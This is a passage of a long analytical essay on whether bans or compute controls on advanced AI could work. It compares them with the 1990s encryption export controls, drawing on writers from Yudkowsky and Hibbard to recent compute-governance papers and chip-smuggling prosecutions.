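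The arithmetic is right, but the answer depends almost entirely on the 1 per cent chance that a ban succeeds. If that chance is *p*, the risk with a ban is (1 − *p*) × 60 per cent, which falls below 20 per cent once *p* is greater than two thirds. Someone who accepted the same two risks but gave a ban a 70 per cent chance of success ought to support it. Yudkowsky offered the figures only as an illustration and had no measurements behind them, but they show how much the argument against a ban depended on the belief that it would fail.

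Yudkowsky (2008) made the point more generally in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He considered strategies that need everyone to cooperate unworkable, because a single defector can ruin them. Strategies that need a majority, of voters or countries for example, sometimes succeed, but only after a movement has spent years building support, and most such movements fail. The most plausible strategy is usually one that needs only a single determined group with enough talent and money. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but he thought it far easier than changing the politics of the whole world.

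By this reasoning, a ban on AI needs everyone's cooperation only if nearly anyone can build AI. If only a handful of companies in two or three countries can build it, a ban needs the agreement of those countries' governments. That agreement would still be very difficult to get, but a lone hacker could no longer defeat the ban.

### Garages and treaties

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, brought the argument to the law reviews in *Accelerating AI* (2010). He cited the Singularity Institute's work and agreed that relinquishment was hopeless. He added that giving up a technology, whatever people mean by it, requires someone to write specific prohibitions and check that others obey them.

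McGinnis thought a ban on nuclear weapons would be easier to enforce than a ban on AI. Building a bomb requires substantial infrastructure and relatively few technologies, yet international institutions had not been able to verify that countries such as Iran and North Korea were following the rules. AI could be developed in many ways, and research on it "can be done in a garage", or at least by institutions no richer than a college. McGinnis doubted that a country could enforce a ban even on its own residents, at least with the technology of the time. He also feared that if the United States gave up AI alone, hostile states would have more reason to pursue it.

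Joy had suggested that scientists take an oath not to do dangerous AI research. McGinnis expected many to refuse because they did not share Joy's fears. He thought governments would not let others keep the oath, because computing matters so much to defence, and companies would tempt them to break it. Even a scientist who wanted to comply could not tell in advance which discoveries would lead to dangerous AI.

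The remark about garages fairly described much AI research in 2010, but it does not establish McGinnis's claim that a ban would be unenforceable. A student can test an idea on a cheap computer, but turning that idea into a machine more capable than people may still take a very large one. He cited Moore's law as a reason to expect powerful AI, so he knew that hardware mattered, but he did not ask who would own the hardware or whether an inspector could find it.

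Later writers repeated his comparison. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with the danger, cites McGinnis for the view that AGI needs much less infrastructure than nuclear weapons and is much harder to detect. The garage also appears in *Regulation and AI Risk*, a LessWrong wiki page by Kaj_Sotala, Niremetal and John_Maxwell. The page contrasts it with Matthew Scherer's 2015 argument that governments might manage to regulate AI because large corporations and public bodies were doing more and more of the research. This chain of citations, from the Singularity Institute to a law review and then to a survey and a wiki, is much easier to document than any influence from the cypherpunks.

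Sotala and Yampolskiy were less pessimistic than the sources they summarised. They noted that the most advanced research tends to need large investments, which even modest surveillance might detect. They saw great difficulties in regulation, because one uncooperative country could undo it, AGI has no clear definition, and researchers who thought the rules silly would at most obey their literal wording. They still supported regulation, writing that many technologies had been regulated internationally and that an arms race to build AGI seemed one of the worst possible outcomes.

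Sotala and Yampolskiy rejected relinquishment, the proposal to give up developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). The environmental writer Bill McKibben had given examples of societies giving up a technology: China abandoned ocean voyages in the 1400s, Japan gave up firearms in the 1600s, and Western countries more recently turned against the pesticide DDT, the refrigerants called CFCs and genetically modified crops. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that China now has a navy and that Japan fought in the Second World War. They added that DDT and CFCs had reasonable substitutes, which AGI probably does not, and that American farmers widely grow modified crops. They also reported that the sociologist James Hughes objected to citing biological weapons as a precedent because countries gave up the weapons but kept the peaceful research, and AGI research has no clear line between the two.

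In "Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk", Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy concluded that no society had ever given up a general-purpose technology like AGI "for good". That is a reason to doubt a permanent ban, but not necessarily a pause of ten or twenty years. Encryption, another general-purpose technology, would have suited their argument well, since a powerful government had recently tried and failed to hold it back. They discussed navies, muskets and pesticides, but did not mention encryption in their sections on relinquishment or regulation. The relinquishment section does include an argument for controlling hardware from the essayist Gwern Branwen, who had pointed out that only a few very expensive factories can make advanced chips.

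### Speeding up safety instead

If nobody can prevent AI, rivalry and the price of computers largely determine when someone builds it. People who worry about it can still try to make sure a safe design exists by then. Yudkowsky called his policy selective support, which meant choosing the technology you want to arrive first and accelerating it. He thought this had a practical advantage over a ban because it does some good from the first donation, while a ban achieves nothing until its supporters have enough political power to pass it.

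He also argued for hurrying because more computing power makes it easier to create an AI but not to make it safe, which takes understanding. As long as building an AI takes more genius than making it Friendly, whoever succeeds will probably be able to do both. But faster chips reduce the genius needed to build one every year, and eventually people who understand very little could produce an AI by brute force, for example by letting a computer evolve programs through trial and error. Safety research would ideally finish before then, and a ban on AI would delay that research while chips kept improving.

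Yudkowsky guessed that making an AI Friendly would take at most a tenth as many programming hours as the rest of the project, so a responsible team could still win a race. This would no longer hold once computing power became extremely plentiful. He wrote that humanity might then survive with ten leading projects, but not with a hundred.

He also wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnology, because he thought a Friendly AI would help people handle nanotechnology more than safe nanotechnology would help them handle AI. The belief that a ban would fail thus gave people who feared AI a reason to try to create it. The Singularity Institute saw building AI as part of speeding up safety work, and it had started a project to do so.

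The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the broader idea differential technological progress. Sotala and Yampolskiy quote his definition, which is to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and accelerate beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous. Selective support means only accelerating the beneficial ones. Someone who thought governments could slow dangerous AI would have reason to do both.

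Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that accelerating safe progress is also difficult, because people often cannot tell which kind of progress is safe. Better computer networks might give a dangerous AGI more machines to seize, or they might be harder to attack. Working on AGI early, while hardware is still primitive, might keep progress slow and gradual, but it might also produce an AGI before anyone knows which designs are safe.

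McGinnis wanted the government to fund safe AI. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would award grants to projects that both advanced AI and included safeguards, as National Institutes of Health panels do for medical research. He did not propose a prize, because nobody could yet define a Friendly AI clearly enough to say who had won. He would have started with a small budget and increased it if the results were good. He noted in a footnote that the Singularity Institute seemed to want the government to stay out altogether.

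### Hibbard's limit

Not everyone in these discussions thought enforcement was hopeless. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin in Madison argued that the Singularity Institute had ignored politics. He expected the dangerous machines to run on $5 billion computers that only wealthy organisations could own, not on the $5,000 computers on researchers' desks. He expected corporations to build AIs to pursue profit and governments to build them to pursue power, and he thought only a public movement, acting through elected governments, could make them do otherwise.

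He also cited the history of cryptography, but he drew the opposite lesson from it to the one the cypherpunks drew. He wrote that a government might seize breakthrough AI research and forbid the researchers to publish, as had happened with research on effective cryptography in the 1970s. The example is weaker than he made it sound, since Diffie and Hellman published the decade's most important cryptographic discovery in 1976.

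Yudkowsky (2003) replied the next day in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answering the critique point by point, but he did not address the cryptography example. He said that Hibbard pictured AI very differently, with everyone's systems improving at about the same rate and a government worker able to tell from a design whether it was safe. Yudkowsky expected one AI to improve itself rapidly and leave the others behind. He worried mainly that people would fail to understand what they were building and destroy the world by accident, and much less that they would deliberately give an AI selfish goals. He knew of no set of guidelines that would protect a researcher who did not already understand the subject well enough to have written them.

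On 26 May 2003 he challenged Hibbard to name one specific regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the chances of a good outcome. He said that no supporter of regulation had yet been able to do so. Hibbard replied three days later in a message also titled *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*.

Hibbard's rule applied to any machine that learns and can perform at least *N* operations a second. Such a machine could have only one initial goal, human happiness, which it would judge from faces, voices and body language after experts on human behaviour had trained it. He suggested 10^15 for *N*, based on experts' guesses about how much computing power human-level intelligence needs. Most weather models would be exempt because they do not learn, and other harmless programs could apply for exemptions.

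In the strict version of his plan, only the government could build learning machines above the limit. It would run a large project with several competing designs, like the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb, and its huge resources would draw talented people away from illegal work. To find everyone else, he proposed several methods:

- **Chips.** Many people can buy chips, but few can make them. The law could require manufacturers to build a detector into every chip faster than a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the limit, that is, 10^12 or 10^11 operations a second. If the chips were working together in a large cluster on one closely connected problem, they would shut down unless the owner had an inspection certificate.
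- **Sales.** Alternatively, the government could allow the sale of such chips only to server centres that it had certified and inspected. He thought slower chips would be quite enough for the pictures and sound that people need at home.
- **Informers.** An ambitious AI project involves many people. Some of them take bribes, and others quarrel and report each other to the police.
- **Treaties.** An international body like the one that inspects nuclear plants would coordinate the inspections, and countries would agree not to use learning machines above the limit for military purposes.

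A milder version would also license private projects, place inspectors on their design teams, and require the designers to prove that they had complied. These controls would be temporary, because after the Singularity the machines, which would hopefully be safe, would take over managing the risks.

Hibbard's chip detector resembled a copyright-protection scheme that computer companies were then discussing and that he opposed. He admitted that he knew little about law enforcement and listed several ways in which the plan could fail. A new kind of computer might put enormous power within reach of anyone with $100 million. Someone might achieve human-level intelligence with only 10^11 operations a second, a ten-thousandth of his limit. Saddam Hussein might buy a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hire geniuses. Still, he thought it overwhelmingly likely that the first intelligent machine would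 appear in a large computing centre, and he pointed to one that ran at 4 × 10^13 operations a second, one twenty-fifth of his limit.

The proposal answers half of Yudkowsky's challenge, because inspectors could enforce the speed limit by counting chips and estimating how fast they run. The happiness rule would be much harder to enforce. Inspectors would need to establish which goals a machine had actually learned, and Yudkowsky had already said he did not believe government workers could judge this. But the speed limit could work without the happiness rule, because if nobody may build a learning machine above the limit, inspectors need not decide whether its goals are good.

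Despite their quarrel, Yudkowsky agreed with Hibbard in his reply of 10 May that the largest computers were the most dangerous. Yudkowsky worried that they might let people create an AI without understanding it, while Hibbard worried that corporations and governments would own the machines. A limit on computing power would have addressed both concerns.

The number is now out of date, since a single data-centre chip can perform about 10^15 low-precision operations a second. A fixed limit set in 2003 would need constant revision or exemptions for an enormous number of ordinary uses. The methods are less dated, and two decades later Yudkowsky's own institute came to favour controls on chips as part of an international halt. At the time, the plan had little effect on how people described the debate. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite a later essay by Hibbard for his call for international regulation,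 and remark that he did not go into much detail.

### The comparison of 2018

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a report that grew out of a workshop in Oxford, made the explicit comparison with encryption. Its 26 authors included Roman Yampolskiy, who had co-written the survey, and Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group that had fought the encryption controls in court. The report covered how criminals and governments might misuse the AI of the following five years or so, and largely left aside the prospect of machines smarter than people.

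In an appendix, Brundage and colleagues listed four similarities between AI and cryptography. Both run on general-purpose hardware, consist of algorithms rather than physical objects, have a very wide range of legitimate uses, and can protect people as well as harm them. For these reasons, they thought governments might default to the controls they had used on cryptography. They argued that governments should avoid this, or at least do it "very cautiously". They cited governments' trouble regulating cryptography and network-security tools through the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among several dozen countries on which exports to control.

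This is advice against copying a particular policy, which is a much weaker claim than that controls would be futile. Brundage and colleagues doubted that governments could prevent misuse solely by limiting the spread of AI code, because some people would not comply and a determined, well-funded attacker could steal the code. But they thought that more secure systems, responsible disclosure of developments that could be misused and greater awareness among policymakers could probably reduce the danger from less capable attackers. They left hardware monitoring for further research, along with the idea of letting customers use a model over a network without giving them its technical details.

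Their interest in hardware also weakens the first of the four similarities. Elsewhere in the same appendix, Brundage and colleagues observe that developers were increasingly training and running AI on specialised chips. They thought this might make it feasible to build security features into the chips, such as one that prevented anyone from copying a trained model off a chip without first deleting the original. Nobody could have protected PGP this way, because it ran on whatever computer its user already owned.

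## The case that advanced AI is not cheap software

Zimmermann wrote PGP on a personal computer, and anyone with a personal computer could run it. AI companies train frontier models, the most capable models of their time, on tens of thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. Critics of the encryption analogy rely mainly on this difference. They generally accept that a government cannot stop people from copying a program, but they think it may be able to stop people from creating a frontier model, because few organisations have enough compute, the computing power needed to train or run one.

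### Chip factories

In *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012), Gwern Branwen considered how governments could slow the growth of computing power. He thought the best place to intervene was the factories that make advanced chips. Without them, people who knew how to design a faster chip could make it only by hand, in tiny quantities.

Few such factories exist because they are so expensive. A leading one cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, $5 billion in 2010 and more than $9 billion in 2012. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was planning another for more than $26 billion, about what the Manhattan Project cost in today's money. Twenty companies could make chips with an older process, but only five could use the newest one. A factory would also be hard to hide, since it can draw 60 megawatts of electricity and need 40 miles of pipe for purified water. Branwen contrasted chips with methamphetamine, which a person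 can make in a bathroom.

Branwen argued that nobody had tried to stop Moore's law in the about sixty years it had held, and that governments had subsidised chip research throughout. Its long run therefore did not show that it was unstoppable. He also pointed out that nuclear weapons had spread to far fewer countries than experts once expected, and that the newer nuclear powers had built fairly crude bombs. He concluded that governments can suppress the most advanced version of a technology more easily than an old and simple one.

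His essay was mainly about brain emulation, which means copying a human brain's workings into a computer. He thought this would take enormous computing power, whereas an AGI written from scratch might need much less if someone found efficient algorithms. Slower chips could therefore make such an AGI more likely to arrive first. The leading companies later built their systems by training large neural networks on huge amounts of compute, so his argument fits today's AI better than he had reason to expect. He was pessimistic about the politics and doubted that China would join an agreement that threatened its economic growth.

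Anthony Berglas had already proposed a moratorium on faster chips. He wrote that a small team of programmers might create an AI anywhere, but nobody could build an advanced chip in a garage. In 2010 McGinnis used the same garage example to argue that a ban was hopeless, but he was referring to AI research rather than chips. Berglas later gave up his proposal and told Sotala and Yampolskiy that he no longer believed anyone could effectively restrict hardware.

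### Four properties of compute

The fullest version of the argument comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin, who had led the 2018 report comparing AI with cryptography, were among the 19 authors. They argue that compute has four properties that make it easier to control than the other things AI developers need:

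- **Detectable.** A large training run takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. The biggest data centres can draw more than 100 megawatts, and one estimate put the number of that size at about 140 in 2023.
- **Excludable.** Whoever holds a chip can cut off anyone else who is using it, and two people cannot use the same computing power at the same time.
- **Quantifiable.** An inspector can count chips and look up how fast they run. Nobody can measure the talent of a research team nearly as well.
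- **Concentrated.** TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre AI chips when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Google and Amazon now design their own, but TSMC makes those chips too, so more competition among designers does not remove the bottleneck in manufacturing.

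Sastry and colleagues also cite the American government's failure in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm as evidence that algorithms are hard to control. They rate compute high on all four properties but algorithms low on the first two. In effect, they accept the cypherpunks' premises about copying and conclude that governments should control the hardware instead.

Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments could keep an international register of AI chips or require cloud companies to report large training runs. Chipmakers could also limit the connections between chips so that nobody could join thousands of them into one machine, an idea close to the detector Hibbard proposed in 2003. Sastry and colleagues do not all support every measure, and they recommend leaving small-scale computing alone.

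The case is much stronger for training a model than for running one. Inspectors would struggle to find every computer running a copy, because a single copy needs relatively little compute. Some narrow systems, such as models built for particular military uses, may also be dangerous without needing much compute to train. Controls on large data centres would miss those.

### PGP and a frontier model compared

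AI companies rarely publish how much computation they use to train their models, but Anthropic released a figure in December 2026. Most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Some of these were among the most capable models of their time.

An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, one chip would need about 7,900 years to perform 10^26 operations, and 25,000 chips would need just under four months. Renting the chips at an assumed $2 an hour each would cost about $140 million. This excludes salaries, failed runs and the experiments before the final run.

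Independent estimates are close to this. Replying to a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic trained some of its Opus models with about 25,000 H100s' worth of compute. He also guesses that such a model has about 3.6 trillion weights and uses 450 billion of them at any one time. At one byte per weight, the full model would fill about 3.6 terabytes.

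| | PGP in 1991 | A frontier model in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to create | About six months of one programmer's time | Roughly $140 million for the computing in one training run |
| People needed | One | Hundreds, besides those who make the chips |
| Hardware to create it | A personal computer | About 25,000 H100 chips for four months |
| File size | Small enough for a floppy disk | Perhaps 3.6 terabytes |
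| Hardware to run it | A personal computer | At least two servers with eight of the latest chips in each |
| Suppliers of the hardware | Many competing computer makers | One dominant chip manufacturer, which depends on one maker of its key machines |

The figures for the frontier model are rough, and the largest models probably cost more. Nesov notes that Anthropic's statement covers most of its 2026 models, so its strongest ones may have used more than 10^26 operations. Woodward and Rogoyski's forecast of more than $1 billion for a training run in 2027 is also for the largest models.

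Advanced AI differs enormously from PGP, and the difference mainly weakens the futility claim's premise that foreigners can write the same program. The model file is millions of times larger than PGP, but it fits on a portable hard drive, so it is still easy to copy. Whether a company can stop people from taking or imitating a finished model is a separate question.

### Why the number of builders matters

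A ban on creating a technology is much easier to enforce on twenty organisations than on a thousand. Suppose each organisation able to build a dangerous AI has a 5 per cent chance of evading the ban, independently of the others. The probability that none of *n* organisations evades it is then 0.95^*n*.

| Builders | Chance that none evades, at 5% each | Chance that none evades, at 1% each |
|---|---|---|
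| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |
| 1,000 | Almost zero (5 × 10^-23) | 0.004% |

For the ban to have the same 36 per cent chance of holding with a thousand builders as with twenty, each builder's chance of evasion would have to be about 0.1 per cent. Inspectors could also watch twenty builders much more closely than a thousand, perhaps by keeping staff at every site, which may reduce each builder's chance of evasion.

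In the example Yudkowsky gave in 2001, a ban was worthwhile only if its chance of success was above two thirds. By this arithmetic, that allows at most seven builders if each has a 5 per cent chance of evading the ban, or forty if each has a 1 per cent chance. He put the ban's chance of success at 1 per cent, which would be reasonable if about ninety builders each had a 5 per cent chance of evading it, and too high if anyone with a computer could try.

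The calculation treats all builders alike, but a government with its own chip industry may have a much greater than 5 per cent chance of evading a ban, and nobody can send the police to shut down its work. An agreement is possible because there are few builders, but it still requires the most powerful ones to want it.

### Falling costs

The most serious objection is that the cost of creating an AI system with a given level of ability falls quickly. Researchers keep finding better algorithms, so reaching that level takes less compute each year.

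Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They used 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then described a model's capability *C* with the equation

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

where *F* is the number of operations used in training, *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. They put *k* at 0.168 and found that *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. To reach the same capability a year later, a developer can therefore reduce log *F* by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77. That is a sixfold reduction in compute.

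If compute prices stay the same, a result that costs $100 million today will cost $17 million in a year, $2.8 million in two years and about $460,000 in three. A training run that needs 25,000 chips now would by then need about 116, which would fit in fifteen servers. Many universities and small companies could afford that, and an inspector looking for enormous data centres would not notice it.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues could estimate *k* from only three families of Meta's Llama models, and the results ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement each year. After three years, the $100 million result could cost from $100 million down to $800. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found a slower rate in an earlier study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. The compute needed to match a well-known 2012 image classifier fell 44-fold by 2019,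 halving about every 16 months. At that rate, the result would still cost about $21 million after three years.

The improvement may also be smaller for people with little compute. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, a method makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient but a run of 10^20 only a tenth more efficient. Ho and colleagues assumed the same rate at every scale because they lacked the data to test this. If Davidson is right, costs may fall sixfold a year for a large company but much more slowly for someone with little compute.

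Developing better algorithms also takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the speed of software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, cutting research compute to a tenth with the same staff would slow progress to about 35 per cent of its former speed. Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favours rules that restrict compute for research. If that is right, chip controls would also slow, but not stop, the algorithmic improvements that threaten to make the controls useless.

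### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's disclosure made the objection more urgent. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. He credited rapid algorithmic progress for how little compute most of the company's 2026 models had needed, and argued that training compute had become a poor guide to what a model can do.

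In Radar Digital's data, three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so the example does not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more chips. Ho and colleagues' rough central estimate is that capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year if training compute stayed fixed, compared with 0.55 units a year for the leading models overall. That would attribute slightly more than half of the progress to algorithms.

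Kaplan's fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish said that rules applying only above 10^26 operations could miss some highly capable models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Anthropic had called that threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, a California law on large AI developers. Since June it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he thought its training was more efficient. That makes the proposal hard to dismiss as an attempt to escape regulation, although the claim of greater efficiency also makes the company look good. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, lowering the threshold tenfold makes up for only about fifteen months of progress.

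On LessWrong, backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He guessed that one of Anthropic's strongest models took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and that newer methods might reduce this to 10^26. That would still be a very large training run. Both could be right, since compute controls may work now and fail in a few years.

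### Export rules and smuggling

Controlling compute also depends on keeping chips from people who are not allowed to have them. The United States has required licences to export advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the Commerce Department administers the rules. By August 2026 the government had relaxed its restrictions, but people were still smuggling chips (Dent, 2026, *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China*).

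Prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in a case involving 130 Nvidia B300 servers and described a senior Nvidia manager as the central figure. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) calls this the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal exports. In the United States, federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company and accused him of helping to smuggle servers worth more than $300 million, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

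*Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the smugglers allegedly worked in four American cases filed between November 2025 and October 2026. A front company bought the hardware legally from an American supplier, the paperwork named a buyer who never received it, and a broker in Southeast Asia sent it on to China. Prosecutors charged eleven people, two of whom had pleaded guilty by the end of November.

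$974 million would buy about 24,000 chips, assuming $40,000 for each chip and its share of the server. That is close to the number Nesov thinks Anthropic used to train one of its Opus models, although the smuggled chips were of several kinds and may have gone to many buyers. The figure covers only the cases that prosecutors found, so the total, which nobody outside the trade knows, could be far larger.

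Some companies may not need to smuggle chips. A CBS News investigation found that Chinese-owned firms based in the United States had obtained advanced chips and that some of them had leased or sold the chips to companies in Southeast Asia, as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports. The Commerce Department responded to diversion by saying it would extend licence requirements to shipments of advanced chips to five countries, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*.

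The evidence shows that smugglers get many chips past export controls. But a smuggled chip does much less damage to the controls than a leaked program, because the buyer cannot copy it. A smuggler who gets 1,000 chips into China has supplied only those 1,000, and supplying the next customer takes another shipment, with more money, more false documents and more people who might talk to the police. Controls can therefore raise the price of compute and limit how much a developer has, even if they don't keep every chip out.

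### The writers who changed their minds

Yudkowsky, who argued in 2001 that a ban on AI would fail, now wants one. In March 2023 he called in *Time* for governments to shut down all large clusters of AI chips, cap the compute anyone could use for training, and keep lowering that cap as algorithms became more efficient. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested that nobody should have more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

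Yudkowsky's view has changed less than it seems, because he still thinks cheap enough computers would defeat a ban. In *Why a research ban?*, on the book's website, he and Soares concede that if people could train powerful AI on widely available consumer hardware, controls "would need to become onerous, and would fail more quickly." They now think governments have time to act before then, because training the most capable systems still takes so many chips.

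They think a limit on chips is not enough, so they also want to ban research into more efficient algorithms, which raises difficulties of its own. If the number of chips needed for a given result falls by a factor of six each year, a four-month training run that needs 25,000 chips today would need only eight about four and a half years from now.

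## What the encryption controls achieved and why they were dropped

The encryption controls had more than one purpose, and they served some better than others. People who cite the Crypto Wars, for or against controls on AI, usually assume that the controls simply failed. They could not stop copies of strong programs from leaving the country, but they probably slowed the use of strong encryption in ordinary software, though nobody has measured by how much. The government also wanted to continue reading foreign messages, and it kept much of that ability even after it gave up the controls.

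### Copies left anyway

PGP had spread abroad from its first release, and customs officers could do little to stop programs like it. The National Research Council committee that studied the policy for Congress pointed out in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) that a floppy disk with an encryption program on it looks like any other. The committee thought hundreds of thousands of people probably had the skill to download such a program from the internet, but it believed the government could control encryption hardware about as well as it controlled other munitions.

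Companies also had legal ways around the rules. An American firm could sell a program's source code, without encryption, to a friendly foreign firm, which could then add encryption and sell the result. A foreign company could buy an American one, and the government generally did not try to recover the products. RSA Data Security, which sold software based on the RSA method, announced that it would help the Chinese government pay its own scientists to write new encryption software.

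The NSA seems to have worried little about amateurs. Stewart Baker, its chief lawyer from 1992 to 1994, described its thinking to Jarvis and Martin for *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a study from Royal Holloway, University of London. He said the agency knew that criminals, terrorists and Zimmermann could all write their own encryption, but believed that any small company that tried would make mistakes the agency could exploit. Baker said the NSA would have taken a deal that guaranteed no company earning more than $10 million a year would write an encryption program.

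### Slower use in ordinary products

The controls could reach only the large companies. The National Research Council committee concluded that the controls had a "nontrivial impact in retarding the use of cryptography worldwide". It started from the software industry's complaint that American firms could not sell strong encryption abroad. More than half of the world's sales of information technology came from the United States, and foreign firms had not filled the gap. They mostly sold separate encryption programs, which people use less than encryption built into a program they already have. In January 1996 the Commerce Department and the NSA reported finding no general-purpose foreign software with built-in encryption.

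Many of the separate programs were also poor. The committee read brochures and manuals for several foreign products and found that one British program accepted a one-character key and an Israeli one accepted an empty key. An attacker could guess such keys at once, however strong the cipher. The committee had no reason to think American products were better on average. It cited a magazine reviewer with no training in cryptography who tested eight popular American programs and opened files protected by four of them in under two hours.

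The controls also weakened software sold inside the United States. A company could cheaply write a second version of a program with a longer key, but it then had to market, manufacture, support and maintain both versions. This was a large expense for a program that ran on 50 kinds of computer. American firms made about half of their sales abroad, so many of them sold everyone the weaker version, which they could export.

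Some firms removed more cryptography than the law required. Kerberos, a program that checks network users' identities, also had a minor feature for keeping messages secret. Most sites that distributed it removed all its encryption code, including the code it needed to check identities. One company told the committee that it had removed every cryptographic function from a product because it expected trouble with the export rules, although the rules exempted some of those functions.

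This is good evidence that the controls had an effect, but not of how large it was. Few Americans used encryption either, although no law stopped them. The committee could not tell whether people abroad went without encryption because of the controls or because they did not think much about security, and guessed that both were to blame. The comparison with Americans is also imperfect, since the controls had weakened the products on sale to them.

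PGP is a useful test because it was strong, free and available abroad throughout the period, yet hardly anyone used it. Mitch Kapor, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told Jarvis and Martin that it was "impossibly difficult to use". The cryptographer Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Dorothy Denning, who had been on opposite sides of the dispute, also thought it was too hard for most people.

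After the export rules were gone in the 2000s, companies quickly encrypted payments and other online business, but the large email providers did not make programs like PGP a standard feature. Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, argues in *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s* (2024) that the reason was the companies' business model. Companies that relied on advertising wanted to collect data about their users, she writes, and had little reason to adopt encryption that would keep them from reading it. Apple and Google did not announce that they would encrypt phones by default until September 2014, according to New America.

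Most email stayed unencrypted long after the export rules ended, so the rules cannot have been the main obstacle to encrypting it. They probably mattered more for web browsers and business software, where customers wanted strong encryption and American companies had it ready to sell. The rules may have delayed strong encryption in those products by several years.

### How quickly outsiders broke the weak keys

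The government could allow the export of 40-bit products because it could read what they encrypted. By the mid-1990s, other people could too. Two early public breaks of 40-bit encryption, in 1995 and 1996, took eight days each, and later ones were much faster.

| Date | Key length | Who found the key | Machines | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1995 | 40 bits | Damien Doligez, INRIA | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days |
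| January 1996 | 40 bits | A student at MIT | One graphics computer costing $83,000 | 8 days |
| January 1997 | 40 bits | Ian Goldberg, University of California, Berkeley | 250 workstations | 3.5 hours |
| July 1998 | 56 bits | Electronic Frontier Foundation | One purpose-built machine costing under $250,000 | 56 hours |
| January 1999 | 56 bits | Electronic Frontier Foundation and a worldwide team | The same machine and many other computers | Nearly 23 hours |

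RSA Data Security, which opposed the export rules, set the challenges from 1997. It offered $1,000 for breaking the weakest cipher, and on 28 January, the day after the contest opened, Goldberg (1997) announced in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?* that he had done it. The Independent's *Security fears give hackers an easy ride in US* reported that he linked idle workstations that together tested 100 billion keys an hour. Trying every 40-bit key at that speed would have taken 11 hours, but he found the right one about a third of the way through. According to Clayton's history of these searches, a group organised from Zurich, with about 1,200 machines, finished only a few minutes after him.

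The 56-bit break did more damage to the government's position, because 56 bits was the key length of its own standard cipher, DES, and the longest that companies could then hope to export freely. Teams using large numbers of computers over the internet had already broken DES twice. The Electronic Frontier Foundation wanted to show that one cheap machine could do it, and built the machine in less than a year. The machine found the key on 15 July 1998, according to *"Cracking DES" Shows How the Electronic Frontier Foundation's Machine Beat Government Encryption* (1998), a press release from O'Reilly, which published a book about the project.

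The machine tested 88 billion keys a second, enough to try every 56-bit key in nine and a half days. Six months later it took part in a combined search that reached 240 billion keys a second (Electronic Frontier Foundation, 1999).

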